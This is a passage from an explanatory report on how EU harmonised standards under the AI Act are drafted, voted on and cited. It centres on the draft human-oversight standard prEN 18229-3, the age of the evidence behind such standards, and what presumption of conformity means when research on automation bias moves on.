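| Standards bodies accept it | 1 month | 0.1 years | None |
| Members approve the work item | 4 weeks, exceptionally 8 (from late 2026) | Part of 3.1 years | Ballot on a new project: 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair decides |
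| Working group writes drafts | Each project has its own dates | Part of 3.1 years | Working draft, then committee draft |
| Enquiry | 12 weeks, or 16 | Part of 3.1 years | Enquiry |
| Committee resolves comments | No limit | Part of 3.1 years | Resolution of comments |
| Formal vote | 8 weeks, or 4 from late 2026 | Part of 3.1 years | Approval stage, within 36 months |
| Standards bodies publish and submit | Submission on publication (since 2025) | 0.3 years | Publication |
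| Commission assesses and cites | Outside CEN and CENELEC's rules | 0.9 years | None |

The voting periods add up to about five months. Most of the 3.1 years therefore goes on writing, negotiating, translating and waiting for meetings.

### Who brings research to the committee

So far only the psychologist has worked to get her finding noticed. A committee could in principle find it without her, but the rule-book doesn't require anyone to look. Committees must "take principally into account" ISO and IEC work, data supplied by members and relevant international organisations, and related work in other committees. Chairs, secretaries and heads of working groups have duties covering impartiality, timetables and paperwork, but they don't have to search the literature. The closest requirement is for the secretariats of dormant committees, which must report outside activity that might justify reviving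 them.

Whether research enters a standard therefore depends on who attends and who pays for their time, since CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) finds that taking part costs a significant amount, that small firms and civil society groups often lack the resources and skills to participate effectively, and that their real impact is often considered limited. Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum told a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee that people with disabilities also face accessibility barriers, particularly at national level, according to the committee's summary (EESC, 2026). They are also among the applicants whom a ranking tool might wrongly rank too low.

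A company that sells ranking software has an obvious reason to pay an engineer to attend standards meetings for three years. It is less clear who would pay a psychologist to attend, since universities reward publications rather than contributions to standards.

Some arrangements reduce the gap. Four European organisations, representing consumers, environmental groups, trade unions and small businesses, can take part in technical work and submit a formal opinion on a draft. Committees must consider these opinions and reply. CEN received 57 opinions in 2025, 15 of them unfavourable. But the four organisations have no vote and can't take part in every technical body. The trade union confederation, which might speak for recruiters, took part in 58 that year, compared with 236 for the environmental coalition.

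A research project can also set up a project liaison, which lets its representative join committee and working group meetings as an expert. CEN and CENELEC started twelve of these liaisons in 2025, including two with the AI committee, one of which concerns AI in manufacturing for small firms. CEN and CENELEC also run a helpdesk for research projects and hold an annual workshop on emerging science with the Joint Research Centre, which in 2025 covered 3D bioprinting. These options are useful for a funded project that already plans to contribute to standards, but would be less useful for a psychologist whose paper happens to be relevant to one.

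### Review, amendment and the technical specification

If the psychologist misses the enquiry, she has to wait for the systematic review. A committee must review each European standard at least every five years, and then confirm it, revise it as a new edition or withdraw it. The committee may start a review early, though in CENELEC the Technical Board has to agree. A committee that reads her paper in the second year could therefore act on it then, but it does not have to review the standard until the fifth, when it can still confirm the text unchanged.

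For standards that adopt ISO or IEC texts, the European committee relies on the review at ISO or IEC instead of doing its own. A presentation for Japanese experts (JISC/JSA, 2026) describes the 2026 ISO and IEC rules, under which a document has a stability date, given as a year. Before that date, the ISO or IEC committee receives a recommendation to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. The review should consider whether the document has become outdated.

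Even an amendment that alters a single clause must go through the same procedures as the original text, including the enquiry, although the Technical Board can shorten the periods in an urgent case. CEN and CENELEC prefer new editions to amendments, and allow no more than three separate amendments to a standard. The only fast correction is a corrigendum, which repairs errors made during drafting or printing. The rules forbid using one to update information that has become outdated since publication.

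When a topic is "still under technical development" or members cannot agree on a full standard, a committee can publish a lighter document called a technical specification. It needs only one 12-week period for national members to consult and vote. The committee must review it within three years and justify any decision to confirm it for another three. Competing specifications can coexist, so one could require recruiters to decide first and another could set out a different remedy.

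That would suit much of the research on human oversight. But a harmonised standard has to be a full European standard, so a company that followed the specification would gain no presumption of conformity and would have less reason to use it.

### Calculating the age of the evidence

The age of the evidence is the time since the last date on which new research could influence the edition now in force. Two quantities determine it:

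- D is the time from that last date to the day the edition takes legal effect.
- R is the time from the legal effect of one edition to the legal effect of the next.

On the day the Commission cites an edition, its evidence is already D years old. The age then rises by one year every year until the next edition replaces it, when it has reached D + R. Because it rises in a straight line, the average is halfway between the lowest and highest values:

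average age = (D + (D + R)) / 2 = D + R/2

The psychologist can use the same formula to estimate her wait. Her finding takes effect after D years if she publishes just before an edition's deadline, and after D + R years if she publishes just after it, because the next deadline is R years away. If she publishes at a random time, she waits D + R/2 years on average, assuming that the committee accepts her finding at the first opportunity.

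In an example of a slow cycle, D is 2 years and R is 8, because the committee reviews the standard after 5 years and needs 3 more to revise it. In a fast cycle, D is 1 year and R is 3. The two rows in between change one quantity at a time.

| Cycle | D (years) | R (years) | Average age | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Faster from enquiry to citation | 1 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
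| More frequent editions | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Fast | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |

More frequent editions account for 2.5 of the 3.5 years by which the average falls here, and for five of the six years by which the maximum falls. But cutting a year from D lowers the average by a year, whereas cutting a year from R lowers it by only six months. Either cut lowers the maximum by a year. More frequent editions still help more overall because D is already too short to cut much, while R can be cut by several years.

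These ages are minimums, because the calculation measures how recent the evidence could have been. A working group may have settled a clause two years before the enquiry, using a paper that was already old. A committee that searched no literature may have used something much older.

### How the calculation compares with measured times

The Commission's 6.1 years run from the drafting of the request to citation, as Orgalim, a European industry association, explains. This is different from the age of the evidence, although that averages six years in the slow cycle. The working group can still take in new research for most of the 6.1 years. The figure also leaves out the time after citation, when the text stays fixed and the evidence ages.

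The measured times give a rough value for D. When the logging draft went to enquiry in May 2026, its forecast publication date was 30 May 2027. If the enquiry began at once and lasted 12 weeks, it ended in August, about nine months before the forecast date. Submission and citation add another 1.2 years, based on the 2024 averages, so D is about two years.

D may now be down to about a year and a half. CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* (2026) puts the Commission's citation time at 0.7 years in 2026, and they now submit standards on publication instead of in quarterly batches. For D to fall to one year, a committee would have to get from the end of the enquiry to publication in under four months, which seems possible only if it accepts hardly any changes.

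To estimate R, suppose a committee starts its review five years after publication and the new edition takes 3.1 years to draft, like a first edition. The two publications are then 8.1 years apart, and so are the two citations if the closing stages take equally long both times. The slow cycle is therefore close to what current rules and averages produce when a committee waits the full five years to start its review. If the Commission had to prepare a new request first, R would be nearly ten years. If the committee confirmed the old text once before revising it, R would be about 13 years, and the evidence would be up to 15 years old.

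The fast cycle looks much less realistic. If drafting takes 3.1 years, a committee could keep R near three only by starting each edition as soon as it had published the last, without giving its experts a break. Otherwise, it would have to draft much faster.

Committees that rely on ISO and IEC texts are slower still. In CEN and CENELEC's data for 2024, drafting a harmonised standard took 3.1 years for European texts and 4.4 years for those based on ISO or IEC work. If the other stages took their average time, a standard based on ISO or IEC work would take 7.4 years in total. CEN and CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) disputes a claim, raised in the European Parliament, that a standard takes eight years on average. The objection is right about the average, but eight years is close to the total for a standard that starts from an international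 text.

CEN and CENELEC blame the extra legal checks for much of the delay. They point out that standards without a link to EU law take only 2.6 years to draft, or 2.7 if they are based on ISO or IEC work. The comparison gives their explanation some support, particularly for standards based on ISO or IEC work, where those linked to EU law take 1.7 years longer. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the checks, because people probably also argue more when writing standards with legal consequences.

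Earlier reforms had their largest effect on D, the time after the standards body adopts the text. The Council document estimates that before the 2012 regulation the whole process took between 9.5 and 11.8 years, of which 5.4 came after adoption. That last part now takes 1.2 years. Preparing the request now takes 1.7 years, up from one year or less, and drafting takes about as long as the lower of the old estimates. Although the total fell by between three and six years, the evidence in a newly cited standard became about four years more recent.

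The effect of any future time savings also depends on which stages they shorten. The Commission estimates that its October 2026 proposal would cut the average time from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal would make the evidence in a standard fresher only if it sped up revisions or the stages after the enquiry. A faster first request would bring the first edition sooner, but its evidence would be just as old on the day of citation.

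The Commission's evaluation provides another check on R. It reports that most harmonised standards now cited in the Official Journal are more than five years old. If standards are spread evenly over their cycles, R must be longer than about 7.6 years when age is counted from publication, and longer than ten years when it is counted from citation. The first estimate agrees well with the slow cycle. In the second case, with D at two years, the evidence behind a typical standard would be more than seven years old on average, and more than twelve by the time a new edition replaced it.

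## The European draft standard on human oversight

The ranking company's engineers will have to look for most of their answers in prEN 18229-3, the European draft standard on human oversight ("pr" marks a draft). National standards bodies opened it to public comment in the summer of 2026, more than three years after the Commission first asked for AI standards. By then the committee had revised the project's scope three times, and CEN and CENELEC had changed the procedure to make up for the delay.

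### How oversight came to have a standard of its own

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. The committee began with a single document, the "AI trustworthiness framework". The German standards body DIN opened a project for it on 9 April 2024. Human oversight was one of several subjects in the framework, which CEN first described as containing general requirements for trustworthy AI and a method for adapting them to particular sectors and applications.

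The European Commission was drafting an amendment to its request by the end of 2024, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The Commission issued the current request in June 2025, after the first deadline had passed, and based it on the Act as adopted.

That autumn the committee divided the framework in two. Part 1 combined logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the working group got Part 1 most of the way to an enquiry. In December the group circulated a revised text with the editor's answers to earlier comments. Experts had until 4 January to ask for an answer to be reconsidered. The group dealt with their requests on 7 and 9 January, and the text then went to the Commission for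 a check before the enquiry.

The combined text was never made public in that form. In March 2026 Serbia's standards body, ISS, registered a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight as *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026*. By 29 May, when DIN opened its own project for CEN's Part 3, that part covered only human oversight. Logging stayed in Part 1, and CEN now lists transparency as Part 2.

Dividing the standard into parts probably makes it easier to update. A committee can change a clause about override screens without reopening the rules on logs. But a recruiter can only interpret a score if the provider has explained it, so a change to the transparency part may also require a change to the oversight part, and the two may not be due for revision at the same time.

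The British draft appeared on 30 July 2026 (BSI, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN published CEN's text on 7 August, charged at least €105.20 for a copy and took comments until 7 October. Early in the comment period, BSI's page showed four comments. The published drafts gave the psychologist a first chance to read the text without joining a committee. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how such standards are developed.

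### The exceptional measures of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, while the framework was still in two parts, the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC stopped the committee from registering new projects that the Commission had not requested, according to the November 2025 issue of ETUC's newsletter. A working group may take up a new proposal only after it has dealt with the enquiry comments on the standards that the Commission did request. The board acknowledged that the market needed some of the postponed projects. A proposal for a separate European standard on overseeing AI agents, for instance, would have had to wait.

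At a meeting on 14–16 October, the boards asked the committee to have small groups of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and limited the groups to people already active in the work. CEN-CENELEC did not name the six drafts in its announcement. The boards also decided that a draft with a positive enquiry vote could be published without a formal vote. The committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing as soon as the first was published.

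Some experts in the working groups objected. ETUC doesn't describe their concerns, but reports that the committee's chair worked with the group leaders on an implementation plan to address them. The committee had 195 people eligible to answer a survey in spring 2025, and some may have worried that a handful of them would now complete a draft the rest had expected to help write. The psychologist could not have joined a drafting group because she was not yet active.

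CEN and CENELEC replied that the groups would only speed up the drafting. Each draft would still go to the full working group "for information and final comments" before the enquiry, which would remain open to everyone. They described the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups.

This addresses the worry about access better than the worry about influence. Everyone can still read the draft and comment on it, but after a positive vote the comments cannot change the edition that companies will use. The evidence will also be older, because the cutoff for new research moves from the end of the enquiry back to the day the draft leaves the working group. The boards have promised to start the next version immediately, which would compensate for this by shortening the interval between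 editions if the same experts are willing to begin again at once.

The rule also gives a national body a reason to vote against a draft it mostly likes. If it votes in favour and the draft passes, its comments go into a file for the next edition, whereas if the draft fails, the working group has to deal with them now.

### What happened to the first completed standard

EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to go through this procedure, and its enquiry failed. It supports Article 17, not Article 14, and covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to make sure it develops and maintains its systems in line with the Act.

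The working group agreed unanimously on the draft on 14 October 2025. The enquiry began on 30 October, according to CEN's *prEN 18286*, and the public had until 22 January 2026 to comment. Too few national members then voted in favour, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The project editor proposed a response to the enquiry's 1,288 comments, and the working group set aside five days in London in early March for people who wanted a response reconsidered.

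CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Later that month, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described it as the first published standard supporting the Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission then cited the standard in an implementing decision that applied from 14 October 2026, and announced the citation five days later.

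EN 18286 moved faster than the earlier estimates. It took 265 days, or just under nine months, to go from the end of the enquiry to legal effect, compared with the two years that the averages suggested for D. It was adopted more than six months ahead of CEN's own forecast of 31 January 2027, and cited three months after adoption, compared with an average of 0.7 years for 2026. So a standard can take effect within a year of the enquiry even when the committee has more than a thousand comments to handle.

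Later standards may not move as quickly as EN 18286 did. It was the first standard the Commission could point to after years of delay, and both sides had strong reasons to hurry. A dozen later standards could be competing for the same officials' attention. EN 18286 also covers management procedures, which depend much less on psychology than override screens do, so the arguments over it were probably different.

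If the enquiry vote had succeeded, CEN and CENELEC could have used the October measures to publish the draft and leave all 1,288 comments for the next edition. The failed vote delayed the standard by some months, but it gave the commenters a chance to change the text.

The same two routes apply to Part 3. If national members approve it in the enquiry, the working group leaves the psychologist's comment for the second edition. If they reject it, the group considers her comment with the others, and the first edition appears later.

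EN 18286 doesn't specify how the ranking company's engineers should design their screen. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC lists human oversight among the subjects the standard covers. But a company can have orderly procedures for designing oversight and still design it badly.

### What the draft covers

National standards bodies such as DIN sell the text of Part 3, but CEN's table of contents is public. The table shows the subject and length of each clause, though not what the clause requires.

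Clause 5, on oversight, runs from page 13 to page 26. After a short clause on objectives, it connects oversight to risk management, under headings that include risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe" and the selection and documentation of measures. The time a person has to react varies between systems. A recruiter has hours or days before a rejection letter goes out, while an operator whose AI controls part of a power grid may have seconds. Another heading covers the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters at least considered systems that act faster than anyone can step in. Further headings cover overload and conflict, and the review of oversight assignments.

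The draft then names three categories of measure:

- Retrospective review. In hiring, this might mean checking a sample of last week's rejected applications.
- Alert-triggered intervention. The recruiter might step in when the tool reports a CV unlike any in its training data.
- Continuous monitoring. The recruiter would watch the rankings as they appear.

The examples only illustrate the terms, and the draft may define the categories more narrowly. Retrospective review takes up about two pages, more than either of the other categories.

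A separate clause covers measures carried out by the deployer, including when a provider may rely on them, "limitations on residual risk" and notifications. A provider's limit on how many applications a recruiter handles per hour could fall under this clause, but the headings do not show whether the draft contains anything similar.

The draft's clause on automation bias has two parts, awareness and testing. Both parts and the next clause begin on page 21, so the clause takes up less than a page. Remote biometric identification, which Article 14 covers in a single paragraph, gets about two pages. Length is a poor guide to strictness, since one sentence can require an expensive experiment. The heading "Testing for automation bias" suggests that the draft may go further than Article 14, which only says that overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency. A warning on the login screen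 will no longer be enough if the clause requires providers to test how people behave with the system, but very little will change if they only have to test that the warning appears.

The remaining headings stay close to the Act. One clause covers training material for the people assigned to oversight and support for interpreting the output. Another sets functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for the "safe state transition", which Article 14 covers in its provision on stopping a system. For biometric identification, the headings include preventing the release of unreviewed identifications, the reviewers' competence, and their independence from one another. Clause 6 covers the instructions for use and the technical documentation, and an annex maps the standard to the Act.

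### Which subjects have firm evidence behind them

The committee had to write about all of these subjects, even where the research was unsettled. The table shows the state of the evidence under each main heading. It covers only the subjects, not the clauses themselves, because how long a clause lasts may also depend on how cautiously it is worded.

| Subject in the draft | What research has found | How settled it is |
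|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | People who watch a reliable system become less likely to notice its failures | Settled for decades |
| Alert-triggered intervention | People miss problems that the tool does not flag | Settled |
| Overload | Checking competes with other work for attention | Direction settled, size unknown |
| Retrospective review | Most experiments test single decisions made with advice on the screen | Little direct evidence |
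| Awareness of automation bias | A warning influenced military cadets but hardly affected the public | Unsettled |
| Testing for automation bias | The bias appears in many settings, but its size varies widely | Firm enough for a test, not for a general pass mark |
| Support for interpreting output | Explanations helped in some experiments and not in others | Unsettled |
| Training material | Trained doctors still followed flawed advice, but no untrained group took part | Unsettled |
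| Override and reversal | People corrected less when correcting took more effort | Narrow evidence on use; engineers can check the function |
| Independent reviewers | Pooled diagnoses were more accurate because errors differed | Promising, but from another field |

Continuous monitoring has the oldest evidence, and most of it counts against relying on monitoring. A clause that accepted a person watching a screen all day as sufficient oversight would conflict with forty years of research. The clause would be much easier to defend if it limited how long a person watches, or required the provider to check whether watchers notice failures.

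With alerts, the recruiter does not have to watch the tool for long periods, but the tool has to detect a problem before it can alert the recruiter. A tool that unfairly ranks a candidate 180th will usually not detect the error. Retrospective review could catch this kind of error, because someone looks at the rejected applications whether or not the tool sent an alert. But it comes too late for a candidate who has already lost the job, and experiments on advice given one case at a time cannot show how well people carry out such reviews.

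The least settled subjects concern what overseers know and understand. The committee had little choice about including them, because Article 14 names awareness of automation bias and correct interpretation of the output, so it could only decide how specific to be. The changing results of the meta-analyses suggest that a requirement for a particular kind of explanation could be out of date within two years. Requiring instead that overseers can interpret the output in a realistic trial would avoid this problem, because the requirement would not depend on which kind of explanation turns out to work.

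No heading mentions AI agents, unwarranted distrust of a correct output, or having people decide before they see the system's recommendation. The text may still cover any of these. The committee would have to add any missing topics in a later edition, or take them up in a new project once the board's stop on such projects ends.

### The international documents

ISO and IEC have been working on human oversight for longer. DIN's *Information technology* shows that their project for a guidance document, ISO/IEC 42105, began in August 2023 and that a draft international standard was ready in November 2025. The ballot on the draft ran until 19 February 2026.

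ISO/IEC 42105 would be easier for the employer to use than the European draft. ISO/IEC intends it for every type of organisation and the whole life cycle of an AI system, and it uses "human oversight" to mean human control and monitoring. The European draft mainly addresses organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It contains requirements as well as guidance, and an auditor can find that a product fails a requirement, whereas ignoring a recommendation is not a failure. A provider could follow every recommendation in ISO/IEC 42105 and still lack the presumption of conformity with Article 14.

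The committee made a similar choice for quality management. It is considering adopting an ISO/IEC standard on AI management systems as a European standard, but ETUC notes that only EN 18286 is meant to have legal effect under the Act.

ISO/IEC 42105 builds on an earlier technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, about controllability, meaning whether someone can take control of an automated AI system. According to ASN's *Technologies de l'information — Intelligence artificielle — Contrôlabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificiels automatisés*, a catalogue entry from Senegal's standards body, the specification covers whether people can observe the system's state and change it, how control passes from one party to another and at what cost, how to handle uncertainty during the handover, and how to verify all of this.

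A controllability test can show that the ranking tool stops within a second of the recruiter pressing the button, but not that she will notice a reason to press it. Engineers need research on automation bias to establish that, and this research changes faster than the mechanics of a handover. Controllability is therefore better suited than the human side of oversight to a document meant to last for years.

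New international projects are starting to address the people who work with AI. ISO and IEC held a ballot until 20 April 2026 on requirements for organisations that introduce human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems share the work. Their AI committee also planned to add concepts about AI agents to its basic terminology. A European committee could later borrow from these texts, but it would then depend on the slower international timetable.

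### The new dates for the high-risk rules

Delays to these standards led the EU to postpone the rules they support. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed making the start date of the high-risk rules depend on when support tools, including harmonised standards, became available, as the December 2025 issue of ETUC's newsletter reports. The proposal also set final dates on which the rules would take effect even if the standards were still missing.

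The European Parliament and the Council dropped the condition about standards and kept only fixed dates. Under their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The link remains only in the recitals, the introductory reasons that help to interpret a law but do not impose duties. Recital 40 gives the late standards as one reason for the postponement and says that the Commission should ensure that supporting measures are in place "in due time". The company must comply with Article 14 even if the oversight standard is late.

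Besides providing legal certainty, fixed dates remove a reason to delay the standards. Many of the experts who write the standards work for companies that the rules will bind. Under the Commission's proposal, a company that wanted more time would have had a reason to prolong the drafting until the latest date. But if a standard is late, fixed dates leave providers to work out for themselves what effective oversight means, including small providers that had no part in the delay and have the fewest resources to do so. The proposal's latest dates would have had the same drawback.

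It is uncertain whether Part 3 will arrive in time. If it takes as long to get from the end of the German comment period to citation as EN 18286 took from the end of its enquiry, it will have legal effect around the end of June 2027, and the ranking company would have five months to adapt its product. If it takes two years, as the averages suggest, it will have legal effect in October 2028, ten months after the company's duties begin.

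The regulation also makes the Commission responsible for guidelines on the deployer's duties under Article 26, which the requested standards do not cover. These guidelines could help with the recruiter's deadline, but following them gives no presumption of conformity. The standards may also apply beyond the AI Act. The regulation moves most of the rules for AI in machinery into machinery law, but until that law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those cited under the AI Act. A clause on safe stopping that the committee wrote for all high-risk systems could therefore apply to a factory robot.

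One drawback of the postponement is that a type of system that lawfully goes on sale before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. The company can keep selling new copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a company selling its ranking tool to private employers could avoid Article 14 for years by making no significant changes to the tool's design.

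Suppose the psychologist's study then confirms that hiding the score at first helps. Rebuilding the screen to hide it might count as a significant change, which would bring the whole system under the high-risk rules. The company would have a legal reason to keep the old screen, even if its engineers agreed with her.

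## What presumption of conformity does when the evidence moves on

Suppose the oversight standard takes legal effect in mid-2027, and that December the ranking company launches a redesigned tool whose override screen follows the standard clause by clause. In December 2029, several good studies show that recruiters using such screens approve nearly every bad ranking. With eight years between editions, the Commission would not cite a corrected standard until 2035. The company needs to know whether it can keep selling the tool until then.

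### How a clause acquires legal effect

An annex, usually labelled ZA, matches a standard's clauses to the law. In the oversight standard, one row might match the clause on overriding an output to Article 14(4)(d), which covers disregarding, overriding or reversing an output. If no row mentions a provision, following the standard creates no presumption of conformity with that provision, even if the standard covers the subject at length.

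The Commission then checks the text. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) requires it to publish the standard's reference "without delay" if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. Once the reference is published, Article 40 of the AI Act applies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, systems that conform to cited standards "or parts thereof" are presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only as far as those standards cover them. The company could therefore follow the override clause, ignore the clause on automation bias, and have the presumption for override but not for automation bias.

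The presumption is also tied to a particular edition. A reference to a standard normally includes a year as well as a number, so a second edition has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. In the months before that, a company that follows only the new edition, which reflects newer evidence, has less legal protection than a competitor still following the old one.

Another limit of Article 40 is that, for high-risk systems, its first paragraph mentions only the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III of the Act, which include Article 14. Quality management, the subject of EN 18286, is in Section 3. In their July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council asked for new standards that support a presumption for both sections, but they left Article 40's first paragraph unchanged, so lawyers may well argue about how much protection EN 18286 gives.

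Citation can also determine whether a manufacturer may assess its own product. Certain product laws, such as the one on toys, allow this if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover all the AI requirements in Section 2. If the Commission withdrew the citation of the oversight standard and put nothing in its place, that manufacturer would need an outside assessor for its next product.

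### Who has to prove what

The company must keep technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. If it has followed a cited standard, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, according to the European Commission's questions and answers.

| The company's position | What the company must show | What the authority must show |
|---|---|---|
| It follows no cited standard | Its oversight measures meet Article 14 | The company's evidence falls short |
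| It follows the cited edition | The tool meets the standard's clauses | Oversight still fails to meet Article 14 |
| It follows only some clauses | The tool meets those clauses, and other evidence covers the rest | One or the other, depending on the clause |
| The Commission has withdrawn the citation | Its measures meet Article 14 | The company's evidence falls short |

An authority can sometimes win a case without evidence from psychology. If the standard required the override button to appear beside the ranking and the company had moved it to a menu, the presumption of conformity would never have applied for that clause.

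If the screen does follow the standard, the authority has to show that recruiters can't use it to oversee the tool effectively. It could run a trial in which recruiters see some deliberately bad rankings, but few authorities are likely to have the staff and money to do this often. The studies from 2029 would provide much of the evidence they need. The presumption therefore protects the company most while nobody has tested such screens, and less once good research exists.

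*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers assess their own high-risk systems in most cases. An authority may be the first outsider to examine the screen, possibly years after it went on sale. Fines for breaching the high-risk requirements can reach €15 million, and sometimes more for large companies.

### Duties that continue after the sale

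Several of the company's duties continue while its customers use the tool. Article 9, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires risk management to be a "continuous iterative process" with regular review. One step is to evaluate risks that show up in data collected after the sale.

According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the company, as the provider, must "actively and systematically" gather and analyse these performance data throughout the system's lifetime, so that it can evaluate whether the system still complies. The data can come from employers or other sources. A published study of the company's own screen would fit this description well. It is less clear whether the company also has to follow research on its competitors' screens.

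Monitoring will not necessarily reveal the problem. The logs could show that recruiters override 2% of rankings, which might mean that the tool is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. To find out which, the company would need to test recruiters with rankings it already knew to be wrong, and Article 72 doesn't specifically require this. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the company's duties begin. The guidance will include a voluntary template, whereas the original Act would have made a template binding.

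According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, the article applies when a provider considers, "or [has] reason to consider", that its system does not conform to the Act. The provider must then immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The provider has this duty even if no authority has complained and the Commission has not changed the standard.

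The exemption for tools already on sale does not help the company in this example, because it launched a redesigned tool in December 2027.

### Whether the company may wait

The company's lawyers could argue that it may keep selling the tool until the Commission withdraws the citation. Article 40 makes no exception for standards that research has made outdated. The Court of Justice has emphasised that a harmonised standard gets its legal effect from publication in the Official Journal (RENFORCE Blog, 2017), which suggests that the effect lasts until the Commission changes what it has published. The Commission also promotes harmonised standards as a source of legal certainty, and they would offer much less of it if every provider had to decide whether a new paper had made the cited text obsolete.

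Article 8 gives these lawyers some support, even though its reference to the state of the art seems to count against them. The article refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, so until experts broadly accept the new findings, the company can argue that the cited standard is the best available record of what experts acknowledge.

The company could also lose its protection by acting early. If it rebuilds the screen in a way the standard does not allow, it loses the presumption for that clause and has to defend the new design with its own evidence, while a competitor that changes nothing keeps the presumption.

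The opposing argument starts from the fact that authorities only presume the tool meets Article 14, and that presumption can turn out to be wrong. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that standards do not replace the binding requirements, and that organisations remain fully responsible for meeting them. The duties to monitor and correct the tool would have little purpose if the company could answer every bad result by pointing to the standard.

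The Act also covers cases where a standard is at fault. Under Article 79, a national authority that notifies the Commission of measures against a non-compliant system must state whether shortcomings in a harmonised standard caused the non-compliance. A provider can therefore follow a cited standard and still break the law, so the presumption is hard to read as a guarantee.

The opposing argument is stronger when the evidence concerns the company's own screen. If a study or the company's monitoring shows that recruiters using that screen miss nearly every bad ranking, the company has reason to consider its oversight ineffective, even without a general consensus among experts. It should then act under Article 20, whatever the standard prescribes.

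If the studies show only that another design works better, though, the company's screen may still be good enough, and the lawyers' argument from Article 8 is stronger. The company could probably wait until the better design becomes generally acknowledged.

The studies in the example concern "such screens", so the company falls somewhere between these positions. It could argue that its recruiters are more experienced than the participants, or that its tool makes fewer mistakes. But making either argument without checking would be risky, because Article 72 requires the company to evaluate whether the tool complies. No court has decided how these provisions fit together, and the duties do not apply yet.

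Even if the company has to act in 2029, the presumption is still useful to it for the two years before. To fine the company for that period, an authority would have to show that the tool broke the law while the company was following the cited text and no good study contradicted that text. A rejected applicant who sues for damages would rely on liability law, which has its own rules.

### How the Commission restricts or withdraws a citation

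Only a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection to a harmonised standard under Article 11 of the 2012 regulation, so the psychologist would have to persuade one of them. The objector explains in detail to the Commission why the standard does not entirely satisfy the law, and the Commission consults a committee of national representatives or other experts in the sector. Before citation, the Commission can publish the reference, publish it with a restriction or refuse to publish it. After citation, it can keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

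The Commission follows different procedures for the two decisions. Before citation, it must take account of the national representatives' opinion but can go ahead without their agreement. After citation, a qualified majority of them can block its decision. Keeping a weak standard out of the Official Journal is therefore easier than removing it later, when evidence against it is more likely to exist.

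Article 11 sets no deadline for either decision, and many consider the procedure too long and cumbersome. The Commission must alert interested groups before it decides on an objection, through a website described on its *Notification system* page. The psychologist could follow the site's feed and submit her study if a government objected to the oversight standard.

A restriction removes the presumption from only part of a standard. In January 2015 the Commission cited EN 474-1, a standard for earth-moving machinery, with a restriction on its clause about what the operator can see from the driving position. Manufacturers could still rely on the other clauses, but had to show in some other way that the operator's view was good enough. The Commission could restrict a failed clause on override screens in the same way, without affecting the clauses on stopping a system or training its overseers.

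RAJ Devices' *European Commission formally objects to device and IVD standards* describes a much larger dispute in the medical device sector, in which the Commission objected to 11 standards, including EN ISO 14971 on risk management. The device laws of the time allowed the Commission itself to object. It wanted companies to stop citing the standards in their technical documentation unless the standards were changed.

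CEN published a new edition of EN ISO 14971 in 2012 without changing the main text. It rewrote the annexes that connect the standard to the device laws, and listed seven points where the text departed from those laws. Under one, manufacturers could not count information given to users as reducing a risk. If the oversight standard had a similar note, the ranking company could not treat a warning on the login screen as a safeguard. On 30 August 2012, the Commission cited the new edition and ended the presumption for the old one, so manufacturers had no transition period.

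Rewriting an annex can quickly correct a clause that requires too little, though it works less well when nobody knows what should replace the clause. The annex to the oversight standard could include a warning that the override screen does not satisfy Article 14, but the engineers would still need a design that does.

Withdrawing the citation altogether leaves the same gap for every subject in the standard. The Commission can ask for a revision, but that has to go through the usual drafting and voting. It could also adopt common specifications, which are its own fallback rules. A government with doubts about one clause may prefer not to object if a successful objection would leave every provider without a usable standard for years.

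### Transition periods between editions

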